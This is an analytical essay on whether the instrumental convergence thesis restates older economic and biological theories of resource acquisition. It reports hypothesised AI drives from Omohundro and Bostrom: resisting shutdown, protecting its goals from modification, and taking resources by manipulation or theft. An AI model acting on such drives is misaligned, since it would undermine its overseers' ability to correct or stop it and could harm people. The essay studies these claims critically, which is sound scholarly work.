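# Instrumental Convergence and Older Theories of Resource Acquisition in Economics and Biology

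## The claim that AI systems would seek resources, and the question of whether it is new

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different goals would seek many of the same means, such as survival, resources and power. People who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) use it to explain how a machine with a harmless purpose could still do harm. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave an influential early version of the claim in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), and the philosopher Nick Bostrom named it in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012).

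Parts of the claim that AI systems would seek resources resemble older theories. Economists have long treated money as useful for almost any purpose, and biologists have long explained why organisms protect their lives and gather energy. The AI claim might therefore be an old theory applied to machines instead of consumers and animals. If so, what economists and biologists know about people, firms and animals, including when they stop accumulating resources, is evidence about AI. If the claim is new, that evidence may not apply to AI, and the claim needs its own support.

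### Goals, means and expected utility

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something an agent wants because it helps to reach a final goal. An agent is anything that chooses between actions, such as a person, a firm, an animal or a computer program. Saying that a program "wants" an outcome is shorthand for saying that its choices favour that outcome. A goal can be both final and instrumental. For example, most people value staying alive both for its own sake and for what it lets them do.

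Economists represent what an agent wants with a utility function, a numerical ranking that gives higher numbers to outcomes the agent likes better. When the agent does not know which outcome an action will bring, it can multiply the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. The sum is the expected utility of the action:

EU(action) = Σ P(outcome | action) × U(outcome)

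The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* introduces the idea with the example of someone planning a long walk and deciding whether to take an umbrella. Suppose the walker assigns a utility of 10 to staying dry without the umbrella, 7 to carrying it in any weather, and 0 to getting soaked. If the chance of rain is 40 per cent, leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, and taking it has an expected utility of 7, so the walker takes it. If the chance of rain falls below 30 per cent, the walker leaves it at home.

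In instrumental convergence, a resource is a means with many uses, such as money, energy, matter or computing power. A walker's umbrella is also an instrumental goal, but it serves very few purposes, and its worth depends on the weather and the nuisance of carrying it. Money would help the walker, and it would also help a neighbour who hates walking and collects stamps.

The formula is based on a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. If an agent's preferences meet certain consistency conditions (for example, they do not run in a circle), the agent chooses as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function. These conditions do not limit what the agent can want, so someone who wants only stamps can meet them.

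### Omohundro's basic AI drives

*The Basic AI Drives*, which appeared in the proceedings of a 2008 conference on artificial general intelligence, contains a list of tendencies that Omohundro expects in sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design. Such systems would tend

- to model their own operation and improve themselves;
- to clarify their goals, represent them as utility functions and behave more like the rational agents of economics;
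- to protect their utility functions from modification;
- to protect from corruption whatever mechanism measures their utility;
- to protect themselves from harm;
- to acquire resources and use them efficiently.

The list of drives has varied. *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (Omohundro 2007), a precursor, lists four: efficiency, self-preservation, resource acquisition and creativity. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro 2013) also lists four, but replaces creativity with self-improvement and includes defence of the utility function under self-protection. Survival, resource acquisition and efficiency appear in every version.

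Omohundro uses "drive" to mean a tendency that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". In 2013 he compared such drives to hunger and fear. Bostrom thinks this comparison is misleading. Most people file a tax return because failing to do so would get in the way of much else that they want, yet nobody feels an urge to file one. Similarly, an AI drive is a conclusion about how to achieve a goal, which a system could reach without feeling any urge.

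Omohundro (2009), *AGI-08 Talk*, is the transcript of a ten-minute talk from March 2008 that gives the argument for the list, built around a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The talk defines an intelligent system as one that tries to accomplish some goal by taking the actions most likely to accomplish it. The argument applies whatever the goal is and however the system works, whether as a neural network or a theorem prover. Once such a system can alter its own software or hardware, better algorithms become very valuable to it, because it benefits from an improvement for as long as it runs. Altering itself is also risky by its own standards, since a mistake that changed its goal would spoil everything it did afterwards. It therefore has reason to study itself closely and to make its goal explicit.

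A system with more than one goal, such as winning at chess and winning at checkers, needs a utility function to weigh them against each other. Omohundro takes the expected utility theorem from economics to mean that an agent that does not maximise expected utility can be exploited, losing resources without gaining anything it values. His example is someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. That person will drive in circles, using up time and energy without ending up anywhere better. Market competition and natural selection work against such weaknesses, but only those that a current competitor has found. A machine that inspects its own design could also look for weaknesses that nobody has exploited yet and repair them. Omohundro therefore expects self-improving systems to come closer than people or animals to the rational agent of economics textbooks.

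The chess robot's remaining drives also follow from its goal. It will guard its utility function, because a later version with another goal would play less chess. (Omohundro sets aside a few odd cases, such as a system that adds a taste for revenge to its goals to deter attackers.) It will resist being switched off, because it could then no longer play. It will also gather space, time, free energy and matter, since having more of them helps with almost every goal, and nothing in a goal about chess counts against hurting people in the process.

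In *AI prediction case study 5*, Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh separate a weak claim, that an AI system of generic design could develop drives such as resource acquisition, from a strong one, that it very likely would. They regard the weak claim as nearly certain, but the strong claim needs further assumptions. Many people reject high-powered careers or make no effort to become more rational, so the strong claim requires either that AI systems be motivated differently or that such people would develop the drives if they became superintelligent. Systems with utility functions would also have to be similar enough for general claims about them to hold, and willing to sacrifice anything else to their goals. The argument from the expected utility theorem further assumes that the gain from being harder to exploit outweighs the drawbacks of becoming a maximiser. The theorem shows that others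 could exploit an agent that does not maximise expected utility, but not that the agent has good reason to become a maximiser. People are inconsistent and lose modest sums to extended warranties and marketing gimmicks, but they do not keep losing money over and over. Full calculation would take more computation than any real system could perform. An agent whose values do not yet take the form of a utility function might also reasonably fear losing some of them permanently in the conversion.

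The same three researchers offer a more modest reading of Omohundro, as a model of simplified artificial agents, much as supply and demand curves model simplified human ones. On that reading, the drives can be useful even where real systems depart from them, because a designer can use the model to explain how and why a particular system departs.

### Bostrom's two theses

Bostrom kept Omohundro's underlying idea and added the orthogonality thesis, which is that intelligence and final goals can vary independently, so "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go with "more or less any final goal". He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and reasoning about means and ends, which does not imply wisdom or good character. An extremely intelligent system could have counting the grains of sand on Boracay, or calculating the decimals of pi, as its only final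 goal.

Bostrom allows for some constraints. A very simple system may lack the memory for complicated goals, and a mind that could rewrite itself and urgently wanted to be stupid would probably not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is about logical possibility, so it does not imply that engineers could easily give a capable system any goal they liked. He does think, though, that a simple goal such as counting sand would be easier to build in than a human-like set of values.

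The separation of ability from goals has a long history outside AI. Bostrom compares it to David Hume's view that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without a desire, and adds that the orthogonality thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) traces the separation to classical decision theory, in which the variables for what an agent knows are independent of those for what it values. The paper argues against this separation on the grounds that organisms evolved to learn what they needed to survive and flourish, so their values shaped their intelligence from the start. This may well be right about how minds have come about so far, and it is a reason to doubt that real systems will have goals picked at random. It is a much weaker objection to a thesis about what could exist, such as Armstrong's narrow claim in *General Purpose Intelligence* that superintelligent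 agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist in our universe.

Bostrom thinks we can predict some of a capable system's behaviour even if it could have almost any goal. If its designers are competent, we can expect it to pursue the goal they meant to give it. If it reproduces a particular human brain, it may keep that person's motives. And if nobody knows its final goal, we can still reason about the means that almost any goal would call for.

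This last idea is the instrumental convergence thesis. In his formal statement of it, Bostrom writes that several "instrumental values" (instrumental goals) are convergent because an agent that attained them would be more likely to achieve its final goal, and that this holds across "a wide range" of goals and circumstances. He infers that these values "are likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". He words his informal version, a few lines earlier, more strongly, using "almost any" where the formal thesis has "a wide range" and "many".

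Bostrom's proposed instrumental goals are self-preservation, keeping one's final goals intact, cognitive enhancement, better technology and the acquisition of resources. He attaches conditions to nearly all of them. Self-preservation matters to an agent whose goal extends some way into the future. Better technology has to bring benefits that outweigh the effort and resources needed to develop it and learn to use it, and an agent with reliable expert advice may have little use for more intelligence of its own. Bostrom warns that even where the thesis applies, observers can use it to predict what an agent will seek but not how the agent will get it, since a very able agent may find methods nobody else has thought of.

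### Useful means and the pursuit of them

Bostrom's sentence contains two claims, joined by the word "implying". In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad calls them Goal Realization and Goal Pursuit. Goal Realization is the claim that certain things would make a wide range of goals more likely to be achieved in a wide range of situations. Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to seek those things.

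It is harder to show that an agent would pursue resources than that resources would be useful to it. Thorstad has many goals that money would serve, but would not rob a bank even with a guarantee of getting away with it, because other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law also matter to him. Something can be useful for each of an agent's goals, taken one at a time, and the agent may still decline to do what getting it would require once it weighs those goals together. This gap does not appear in Omohundro's example of a chess robot, which has only one goal and so nothing to weigh against it. For an agent with several goals, inferring pursuit from usefulness requires a further premise about how the agent weighs them, which Bostrom's sentence does not supply.

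The pursuit of resources also varies in degree. Most people pursue some money, few would rob for it, and hardly anyone sets out to rule the world. Thorstad argues that the case for an AI catastrophe requires AI systems to pursue resources on the largest scale, which is a much stronger claim than Bostrom's "likely to be pursued".

Later writers often define instrumental convergence by usefulness alone, then assume or argue that agents will pursue what is useful. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, describes a convergent instrumental goal as one that is useful for many final goals, and concludes that the claim about power has at least an element of truth. But Tarsney thinks the claim may predict little, because without substantive information about an agent's final goals, one cannot always tell which of its options gives it more power. *Questioning Instrumental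 Convergence in RLVR* (2026), which studies the language model OLMo-3 at successive stages of training, treats the thesis as the conditional claim that such means may be useful, under some conditions, to a sufficiently capable and goal-directed agent.

### What would count as a restatement

Calling one theory a restatement of another can mean any of three things. The newer theory may make no assumptions about agents and their surroundings that the older one did not already make. It may reach its conclusions by the same steps, under different names. Or it may predict the same behavior in the same circumstances, including when an agent has enough resources and stops acquiring more.

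A theory can fail one of these tests and pass another. Lagrange's mechanics starts from a different principle than Newton's and reasons differently, yet it gives the same planetary orbits. Conversely, if an economist changes one assumption about a consumer's tastes and keeps every step of the reasoning, the forecast of what the consumer buys may be completely different. Bostrom's two claims also need separate testing, because an older theory might contain the claim about usefulness but not the one about pursuit.

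Omohundro's open borrowing from older theories also does not settle whether the claim is new, because a new conclusion can be drawn from existing ideas. He presented the 2007 framework as an outgrowth of von Neumann's work on microeconomics, and the 2008 talk treats markets and natural selection as two forces that push agents towards rationality.

There are four answers to the question of whether the claim is new. The first is that it restates economics, since the standard theory of choice under a budget already treats money as useful for almost any end. The second is that it restates biology, since natural selection already explains why creatures with very different ways of life all protect themselves and collect energy. The third is that the AI version adds something, and those who hold this view point to goals that no person or animal has, agents too strong for any rival to restrain, and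 mathematical theorems about power-seeking. The fourth is that the sound part of the claim is old, and that what the AI version adds is not yet supported.

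## The case that it restates economics

Omohundro predicted how AI systems would behave using an existing theory of agents, von Neumann and Morgenstern's, which graduate students of economics still learn. In *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, Omohundro (2007) uses the common nickname for the agent in this theory, *Homo economicus*, and calls the name ironic, because the theory describes people rather badly. The field of behavioural economics studies how people depart from it.

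If the AI thesis takes its idea of an agent from economics, its conclusion that the agent will want resources may come from there too. Economists have a short proof that more money never makes a consumer worse off, whatever the consumer's preferences. They also have a theorem about people who want to keep their options open, and a theory of why planners with different aims build up the same stocks along the way. These three ideas cover much of what the AI thesis claims.

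### From the economic agent to the pursuit of resources

Omohundro thought it would be hard to argue that an AI system with a complicated history must meet the consistency conditions behind the expected utility theorem. He argued instead that an agent that violates these conditions wastes resources, as a traveller does by driving in circles, and he called such weaknesses vulnerabilities. He also gave the example of a bird that mistook its reflection in a car bumper for a rival and flew at it for hours, returning every day for a month.

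The resources in this argument are the physical ones that every action and computation uses: space, time, matter and free energy (energy that can do useful work). Omohundro describes a rational AI system as a device for turning these resources into expected utility. For example, a wealth-seeking system would turn them into money, and an altruistic one would turn them into world peace.

The four drives in Omohundro's 2007 list are four ways for an agent to raise its expected utility. It can use its resources more efficiently, prevent their loss, acquire more, or find new ways to turn them into something it values. Omohundro later added that an agent that acquires a resource early can use it for longer and keep others from getting it first, which also gives it a reason to explore. An agent can hold back from a drive, but doing so usually lowers its expected utility.

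The argument treats agents as irrational when they waste resources, then concludes that rational agents will gather them. An agent with no use for time or energy would lose nothing by flying at a bumper all day, so the argument that AI systems will become rational already assumes that resources are useful to them. That assumption is reasonable if nearly all goals require resources, but Omohundro did not need to study machines to reach it.

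Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, applies the drives to any system that is trying to accomplish something, including companies, committees, insect hives and bacteria. He makes an exception for some "perverse" goals, such as turning oneself off. In an earlier talk, he compared present-day corporations to intelligent agents whose utility function is profit. If firms and AI systems seek resources for the same reason, economists who study firms have already been studying the phenomenon. Omohundro recalls that some audience members rejected the comparison, standing up red in the face to shout that economics does not describe intelligence.

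### Dividing resources among uses

An agent also has to decide how to allocate the resources it has. Omohundro's resource balance principle says that each part of a system should make the same marginal contribution to expected utility, so that one more unit of a resource would bring the same gain wherever it was added. He illustrates this with the design of a human body. A larger heart pumps blood better and larger lungs take in more air, but the two compete for space in the chest. If a little more heart would do more good than the same volume of lung, the designer should enlarge the heart and shrink the lungs until shifting space between them no longer helps.

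He applies the rule to memory storage, to the split between memory and processing hardware, and even to which concepts should have short words. A system should give each memory as much storage as its likely usefulness in future decisions justifies, so it keeps a full record of an encounter with a tiger, compresses less important experiences and discards those that will never matter again.

In symbols, an agent that divides a total R among uses r₁, r₂ and so on, and wants to make U as large as possible, should arrange that

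∂U/∂r₁ = ∂U/∂r₂ = … = λ

for every use that gets a share. Economics students meet this condition early. A consumer who is spending well gets the same extra utility from the last pound spent on food as from the last pound spent on clothes, since otherwise moving a pound from one to the other would be an improvement. Hermann Heinrich Gossen stated the rule for consumers in 1854. Omohundro acknowledges that economists and ecologists had already studied particular cases of his principle.

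The number λ also helps predict how far an agent will go to get more of a resource, because it measures what one more unit is worth to the agent. Suppose a chess robot has 100 computers to divide between studying openings and studying endgames. Its utility is 2√a + √b, where a is the number of computers on openings and b is the number on endgames. An even split gives 21.2. The best split is 80 and 20, which gives 22.4, and at that point one more computer is worth about 0.11 wherever the robot puts it. With 200 computers, the best split is 160 and 40, and one more is worth only about 0.08.

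Now suppose that the time and effort of getting another computer lower the robot's utility by 0.1. It will acquire more when it has 100 but stop at 125. Standard economics therefore covers both the usefulness of resources and their pursuit, the two claims that Thorstad separates in Bostrom's thesis. How much an agent pursues depends on how quickly its gains shrink and how much utility it gives up to acquire more. We can't work out either one just from knowing that resources are useful to the agent.

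### Why a larger budget never hurts

The most general result about the usefulness of money belongs to the theory of the consumer. Let x be a basket of goods, listing how much of each the consumer buys, and let p be the list of prices, so that p·x is the total cost of the basket. The consumer has a budget of m and a utility function u that ranks baskets. The indirect utility function gives the most utility the consumer can get at those prices with that budget:

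v(p, m) = max u(x) subject to p·x ≤ m

Economists call the utility of money indirect because consumers do not value money in itself. Its value comes from the best basket of goods it can buy, so money is an instrumental goal in Bostrom's sense.

At fixed prices, v never falls as m grows. If a consumer's budget rises from £100 to £200, they can still buy every basket they could buy before, as well as some they couldn't. Their best choice is therefore at least as good as it was, because the earlier favourite is still available. The proof requires only that u has a best basket within each budget, so the result holds whether the consumer is generous or cruel.

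Two consumers with exactly opposite tastes can both want more money. Vera's utility is the number of concerts she attends minus the number of fishing trips she takes. Max's utility is the number of fishing trips minus the number of concerts, so he ranks all baskets in the opposite order. A concert costs £20, a fishing trip costs £10, and each of them has £100. Vera buys five concerts and Max buys ten fishing trips. When their budgets double, she buys ten concerts and he buys twenty trips, which doubles the utility of each. Yet each would be worse off with the other's basket than with nothing.

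This is very nearly the AI thesis about resources, and it is the strongest support for calling that thesis a restatement of economics. Every step of the proof still works if Vera and Max are replaced with a machine that calculates digits of pi and a machine that counts grains of sand, and pounds are replaced with computing power.

The proof depends on how the economist describes the problem. The constraint uses ≤ rather than =, so the consumer may leave money unspent. Someone who had to spend every pound might well be worse off with more of them. The function u also ranks only baskets of goods, so it cannot express a preference about the budget m itself, such as a monk's wish to own nothing. The proof therefore holds whatever the consumer likes to buy, but it does not cover preferences about having money.

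The result is also weak because it allows indirect utility, v, to stay level as the budget grows. A third consumer, Ines, wants only to hear one concert. Her indirect utility rises when her budget reaches £20 and stays level from then on, so she has no reason to earn more. Someone who wants neither concerts nor fishing has the same indirect utility at every budget, and so has no reason to earn anything. Both satisfy the theorem, because v never falls for either of them.

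### Keeping options open

Much of the appeal of money is that people can save it before they know what they will want it for, whereas the textbook consumer already knows what she likes. *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (Kreps, 1979) gave economists a way to describe this. In it, a person first chooses a menu and later picks one item from it, much as someone books a restaurant on Monday and orders dinner there on Friday.

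If the person already knows what they will order, a menu is worth exactly as much as the best dish on it. Combining the menus of two restaurants would then give them nothing that the better of the two did not already offer. Kreps wanted to allow for people who strictly prefer the combined menu to either one alone. He assumed that the person can rank all the menus that can be made from a finite set of items, and that the ranking meets two conditions:

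- a menu is at least as good as any smaller menu contained in it, which is the preference for flexibility;
- if adding some items to a menu brings no improvement, adding the same items still brings none after the menu has grown in other ways.

He proved that a person whose ranking meets these conditions chooses as if uncertain about their own future tastes. Each possible taste s has a utility function u_s, and the value of a menu A has the form

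V(A) = Σ μ(s) max u_s(x), with the maximum taken over the items x in A

where μ(s) is the weight on taste s. For each taste, the person works out how good the best item on the menu would be, and then adds up the results with their weights.

Suppose a diner thinks there is a 60 per cent chance of being in the mood for fish on Friday and a 40 per cent chance of wanting steak. If the diner wants fish, fish is worth 10 and steak 4. If the diner wants steak, steak is worth 10 and fish 2. A restaurant that serves only fish is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.8, and one that serves only steak is worth 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 10 = 6.4. A restaurant that serves both is worth 10, because the diner can order the preferred dish in either mood. Adding a chicken dish worth 3 in both moods would leave the value at 10, because flexibility is valuable to the diner only if it might change the order.

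Money fits this formula well because a budget is in effect a menu of all the baskets it can buy. If A is a budget set, the maximum for each taste is the indirect utility of a consumer with that taste, and V is an average of these indirect utilities. None of them falls as the budget grows, so neither does V. Nehring (1999) made the link explicit. He used an axiom about preferring more opportunities in expectation to characterise people who maximise expected indirect utility, and his method also gives a simple proof of Kreps's theorem. POWER, a measure that Alexander Turner and colleagues use in their theorems about AI, likewise averages how well an agent could do over many possible goals.

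The weights in Kreps's formula look like probabilities, but a person's choices among menus don't reveal them. Sadowski (2013), in *Contingent preference for flexibility*, explains that one can change the weights and rescale the utilities to compensate without changing the ranking of menus. If the diner's two moods get equal weight, and we multiply every utility in the fish mood by 1.2 and every utility in the steak mood by 0.8, the three restaurants are still worth 6.8, 6.4 and 10. An observer who sees the diner choose the larger menu learns that both dishes might matter, but not how likely either mood is.

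Sadowski shows how extra information can resolve this. In the example, a retailer negotiates a contract with a supplier before knowing whether demand will be high or low, and values the right to choose the quantity later. If the contract can depend on a public indicator that shifts the odds of high demand, such as consumer confidence, the retailer's choices among contracts can reveal its beliefs about demand.

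Kreps's first condition rules out some familiar behaviour, such as a dieter preferring a smaller menu and booking a restaurant because it serves no dessert. The theorem also concerns people who are unsure of their own tastes, whereas Omohundro's chess robot knows its goal and guards against any change to it. The robot can still gain from holding resources that serve several purposes, because it does not know which opponents, breakdowns or discoveries it will meet. The sum has the same form if s stands for a possible situation instead of a possible taste. If the robot knew exactly which computer it would need and when, it would gain nothing from being able to choose a different one.

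### Different ends, the same road

Indirect utility and Kreps's theorem show that agents with different goals would welcome the same means. In some results from turnpike theory, a branch of growth economics, such agents also take the same steps to accumulate those means. Turner and colleagues cite turnpike theory as a precedent for their work on power-seeking.

Robert Dorfman, Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow popularised the name in a 1958 textbook, which compared economic growth to a journey near a turnpike, or toll motorway. A driver going only a few miles will keep to the minor roads, but one going a long way will join the motorway even if it is a little out of the way at both ends, because the higher speed makes up for the detour. Drivers with quite different destinations will therefore spend most of a long journey on the same road.

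In the economic version, a planner has stocks of several goods and cares only about the stocks on some final date. Some mixtures of goods grow faster than others, because each good helps to produce the rest. Von Neumann analysed an economy of this kind in the 1930s and described the path of balanced growth on which it expands fastest. Under suitable assumptions, a planner with a distant final date should move the economy towards that path, stay close to it for most of the period, and leave it near the end to reach the desired mixture.

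An example with invented numbers shows why the length of the period matters. Suppose that machines and fuel, held in equal amounts, grow by 10 per cent a year, that a stock of either one alone grows by 4 per cent, and that changing a stock from one mixture to another uses up a tenth of it. A planner starts with 100 units of machines and wants as many machines as possible at the end. Over three years, holding only machines gives 112 units, while switching to the balanced mixture and back gives 108. Over twenty years, holding only machines gives 219 units, while switching and switching back gives 545. A second planner, who starts with 100 units of fuel and wants only fuel, would get the same results. Over twenty years, then, both planners do best to switch to the balanced mixture at the start and hold it until the end, even though each ultimately wants only one of the two goods.

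This is a closer precedent for the AI thesis than the consumer with a larger budget, because the planners do pursue the same intermediate stocks. But it depends on more conditions. The planners must look far ahead, growth must be possible at a known rate, and they must be willing to wait. Someone who needs the fuel to get through this winter has no reason to invest it in growth.

### Primary goods and other precedents in philosophy

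Philosophers have used the same kind of reasoning. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls imagined people choosing the basic principles of their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their place in it or what they will want from life. Rawls gave them a way to compare the options with a list of primary goods, which a rational person would want whatever else they wanted. The list contains rights and liberties, opportunities, income and wealth, and the social conditions of self-respect.

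Someone behind Rawls's veil of ignorance resembles Kreps's diner, who has to choose a menu before knowing what to order. Rawls also used the argument for why more wealth never lowers a consumer's indirect utility. He granted that some people might turn out not to want a larger share of wealth, for religious or other reasons, but replied that nobody would force them to take it. However, he did not let the parties average over the tastes they might have, because he thought they would have no basis for assigning probabilities and would give priority to the worst position they might end up in.

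Thomas Nagel objected in 1973 that Rawls's primary goods are not equally useful for all ways of life. Wealth and liberty serve a person with individual plans better than someone whose idea of a good life depends on a close community with shared values. A resource can help with a very wide range of goals and still help with some much more than others. Rawls later based the list on what free and equal citizens need, so his theory covers members of a democratic society but not other possible agents.

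In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin says that the idea of convergent instrumental reasons, which are reasons to act that agents have almost regardless of their goals, is not new. Sharadin gives five precedents, one of which is Rawls's primary goods. On a common reading of Immanuel Kant, people with limited abilities will sometimes need help whatever they are trying to do, so they have reason to want a world in which people help one another. Christine Korsgaard argues that all rational agents have reason to value their own capacity to have goals. Mark Schroeder holds that reasons for action come from desires. To explain how moral reasons could still apply to everyone, he suggests that some actions might promote an agent's desires whatever they are. Epistemic instrumentalists think that people have reason to follow the evidence because it serves their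 goals, and they add that accurate beliefs help with nearly any goal.

Sharadin points out that all five arguments reach optimistic conclusions, that agents have reason to help, cooperate, respect others or believe what the evidence supports. Bostrom used the same form of argument to reach an alarming conclusion, that a very capable agent would have reason to acquire extreme amounts of physical resources almost whatever its goals. Sharadin argues that this conclusion fails on the leading philosophical accounts of what it means to promote a goal.

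Sharadin's list is good evidence that the form of reasoning is old. It is weaker evidence that the claim about resources is old, since Rawls's theory is the only one of the five that lists wealth as useful. Consumer theory is the better precedent for that claim.

### Prices and unlimited wants

Textbook consumer theory makes more assumptions than the AI thesis requires. The consumer buys from willing sellers at prices she cannot change, and she owns her money securely. Bostrom and Omohundro do not assume that a market exists. A machine alone on a distant planet could still use energy and matter, but it would have no use for money because it would have nobody to trade with.

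The proof about budgets, however, assumes only that an agent with more resources can still do everything it could do with fewer, so it does not require a market. The proof still holds if we replace the set of goods an agent can afford with the set of things it could accomplish with a given amount of energy, which involves no prices. The planner in turnpike theory does not need to buy or sell anything either.

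Removing the market matters more for how agents acquire resources. A consumer gets money by working or selling something, so somebody else has to agree. Omohundro expects an AI system to take what others have "by trade, manipulation, theft, domination, or murder", unless its designers give it goals that rule some of these out. The theory of the consumer covers only trade, but other parts of economics cover more. Gary Becker's 1968 analysis of crime treats theft as a choice that depends on the likely gain and the likely punishment. Omohundro reasons the same way when he says that even psychopathic agents will behave properly in a society that reliably punishes them by more than they could hope to gain. Economists can also model agents of unequal strength, as in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), where an AI's utility never falls as its resources grow.

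Other agents also complicate any claim that more is never worse. A larger budget keeps all the old options open only if nobody else reacts to it. A household that becomes visibly rich, for example, may attract burglars. Thomas Schelling, who studied bargaining and conflict, gave many examples in which people gain by giving up an option, such as an army that burns the bridge behind it so that the enemy knows it cannot retreat. Game theorists in economics have known this for decades, and it limits the economic and AI versions of the claim in the same way, so it is no reason to think the AI thesis is new.

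The proof shows only that a larger budget never lowers utility, which is true even for Ines, with her single concert. To conclude that more money always helps, economists usually add the assumption that the consumer never reaches satiation, the point beyond which more brings no further benefit. In its standard form, the assumption is that however good a basket is, some other basket very close to it is better. Indirect utility then rises with every increase in the budget, and the consumer spends all of it. The assumption is a convenient description of ordinary shoppers, but nobody derives it from rationality, and Ines's preferences are perfectly consistent without it.

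Bostrom's thesis makes no such assumption, and he claims only that resources help with a wide range of goals. Omohundro's main example does assume it, because his robot's utility is the number of chess games it wins, which has no upper limit. In the 2007 talk he allows that designers could give AI systems goals with built-in limits on resource use, but says that such systems would always be under pressure to get more if they could. The economics he relies on does not support "always". If a larger budget would not improve the best outcome an agent can reach, extra resources are worth nothing to it, and any cost of acquiring them is enough to make it stop.

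## The case that it restates the biology of survival

Animals as different as limpets, lions and honeybees all take in energy, protect their bodies from damage and avoid wasted effort, without any understanding of economics. Omohundro expects the same tendencies in AI systems. Biologists already have a well-supported explanation for these shared behaviors in animals. If it also applies to machines, the instrumental convergence thesis may restate it.

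### Hunger, fear and natural selection

Biologists explain a behaviour in two ways. A proximate explanation describes the mechanism inside the animal that produces the behaviour. An ultimate explanation describes how animals came to have that mechanism.

Homeostasis drives much of eating and drinking. It is the physiologist Walter Cannon's term for the way a body keeps its temperature, water and blood sugar within narrow limits. Some corrections, such as shivering, are automatic. Others require the animal to act, and the state that prompts the action, such as hunger or thirst, is called a homeostatic drive. When a person loses water, their blood becomes saltier and cells in the brain respond to the change, so the person feels thirsty and drinks. The thirst fades within minutes of drinking, before most of the water has reached the blood.

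In a simple model, the strength of a drive D is the gap between the body's present state H and a target H*:

D = |H* − H|

An animal that acts to reduce D looks for food when it is short of energy and stops eating when it reaches the target. The target may be far above what the animal needs today, as when a bear fattens itself for winter. Omohundro's chess robot has no such target, because it always has a use for more resources.

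The ultimate explanation is natural selection. Animals differ in how readily they eat, flee or feel pain, and they pass on some of these differences to their offspring. Those that starved or walked up to predators left fewer descendants, so today's animals mostly descend from those that did neither, and no animal had to understand why food is useful for this to happen.

Such mechanisms fit the conditions in which an animal's ancestors lived, and they can fail when conditions change. The dodo evolved on Mauritius without large predators and showed little fear of the sailors and rats that arrived. It had as much to gain from running away as any other bird, but had inherited no tendency to do so.

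### Competition for energy

In *Contribution to the Energetics of Evolution* (1922), the biophysicist Alfred Lotka gave a general explanation of why living things gather energy. He started from the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann's remark that organisms compete above all for available energy, meaning energy that can do useful work. Organisms that are better at capturing this energy and using it to preserve their species will become more common. At first they may only take energy from rivals. But if a source of energy is unused, organisms that can tap it will increase the total flow of energy through living things. Lotka concluded that natural selection tends to make this flow as large as possible, "so far as compatible with the constraints" on the system.

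The flow can grow even if the amount of living matter does not. Lotka calculated that American farms produced enough food each year for about 105 million people. If crops grew twice as fast and farmers harvested them twice a year, the same land could feed twice as many people without more plants in the fields at any one time.

*Maximum power in evolution, ecology and economics* (Hall and McWhirter, 2023) traces the later history of this idea and explains why energy matters so much. An organism can divert energy "to whatever contingencies" it faces, such as growing, fighting an infection or escaping a predator, and one with more energy can produce more offspring. This is very close to what Bostrom and Omohundro say about resources, because energy has many uses and so creatures with different needs all benefit from having it.

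Physics implies that organisms need energy, but not that an organism that captures more will leave more descendants, since hunting for extra food takes effort and exposes the hunter to danger. Bettencourt therefore goes too far in *Maximum Power as a Physical Principle of Evolution* by writing that Lotka's idea must be true because it follows from the laws of physics. Lotka was more careful. He pointed out that selection can only work on the types of organism that happen to arise, so a tendency of selection is not automatically a tendency of evolution. He also left it to others to work out what the constraints were. He thought that where the supply of energy is limited, the advantage goes to the organism that uses it most economically.

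The ecologist Howard Odum and the physicist Richard Pinkerton later argued that speed and efficiency conflict. In their example, a falling weight lifts a load over a pulley. If the load is nearly as heavy as the weight, little energy is wasted but the load rises very slowly. If the load is very light, it rises quickly, but most of the energy turns into heat when the weight hits the ground. A load in between yields the most useful work per minute, and they estimated that about half the energy is then lost. An organism racing its rivals to a food source may therefore do best by being wasteful, while one living on a fixed ration needs to be efficient.

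### Rising power in the history of life

If Lotka was right, the fossil record should show organisms using more energy over time. The palaeontologist Geerat Vermeij argues that it does in *Power, competition, and the nature of history* (2019). He uses "power" in the physical sense of energy taken up and spent per unit of time, which is unrelated to Turner's POWER. Organisms compete for locally scarce resources, and the winners tend to be those that use more power, for example by moving faster, growing larger or keeping their bodies warm. Their prey and rivals then either adapt, often by becoming more powerful, or retreat to places with less energy and fewer competitors.

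The volume of the largest organisms has grown by about 18 orders of magnitude since early microbial life, mostly in two jumps, one when complex cells appeared and one when animals did. Flowering plants raised the maximum rate of photosynthesis on land at least fourfold, starting about 100 million years ago. Mass extinctions interrupted these increases, but Vermeij estimates that the setbacks and recoveries took up less than 4 per cent of the past 540 million years.

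These figures describe the most powerful organisms of each period. Vermeij stresses that most lineages stay at low power or move towards it, and that many losers in competition survive perfectly well. The biological record therefore supports the claim that a few organisms, rather than nearly all, accumulate as much energy as they can, and that these few change the conditions under which the rest live.

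Even the narrower claim has a rival explanation. Life began small and weak, with little room to become smaller or weaker, so maximum size and power would have risen even if lineages had varied at random. Vermeij replies that competition and adaptation are universal among living things, so a model without them applies almost nowhere. This is a good reason to think that competition contributed to the trend, but it does not establish how much.

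### Survival as a means to reproduction

Natural selection does not favour survival for its own sake. A sockeye salmon spends years feeding at sea and then returns to fresh water to breed. It stops eating, its digestive organs shrink, and it uses its stored energy to swim upstream and produce eggs or sperm. It dies within weeks of spawning. Most species of Pacific salmon breed only once, while some Atlantic salmon survive to breed again.

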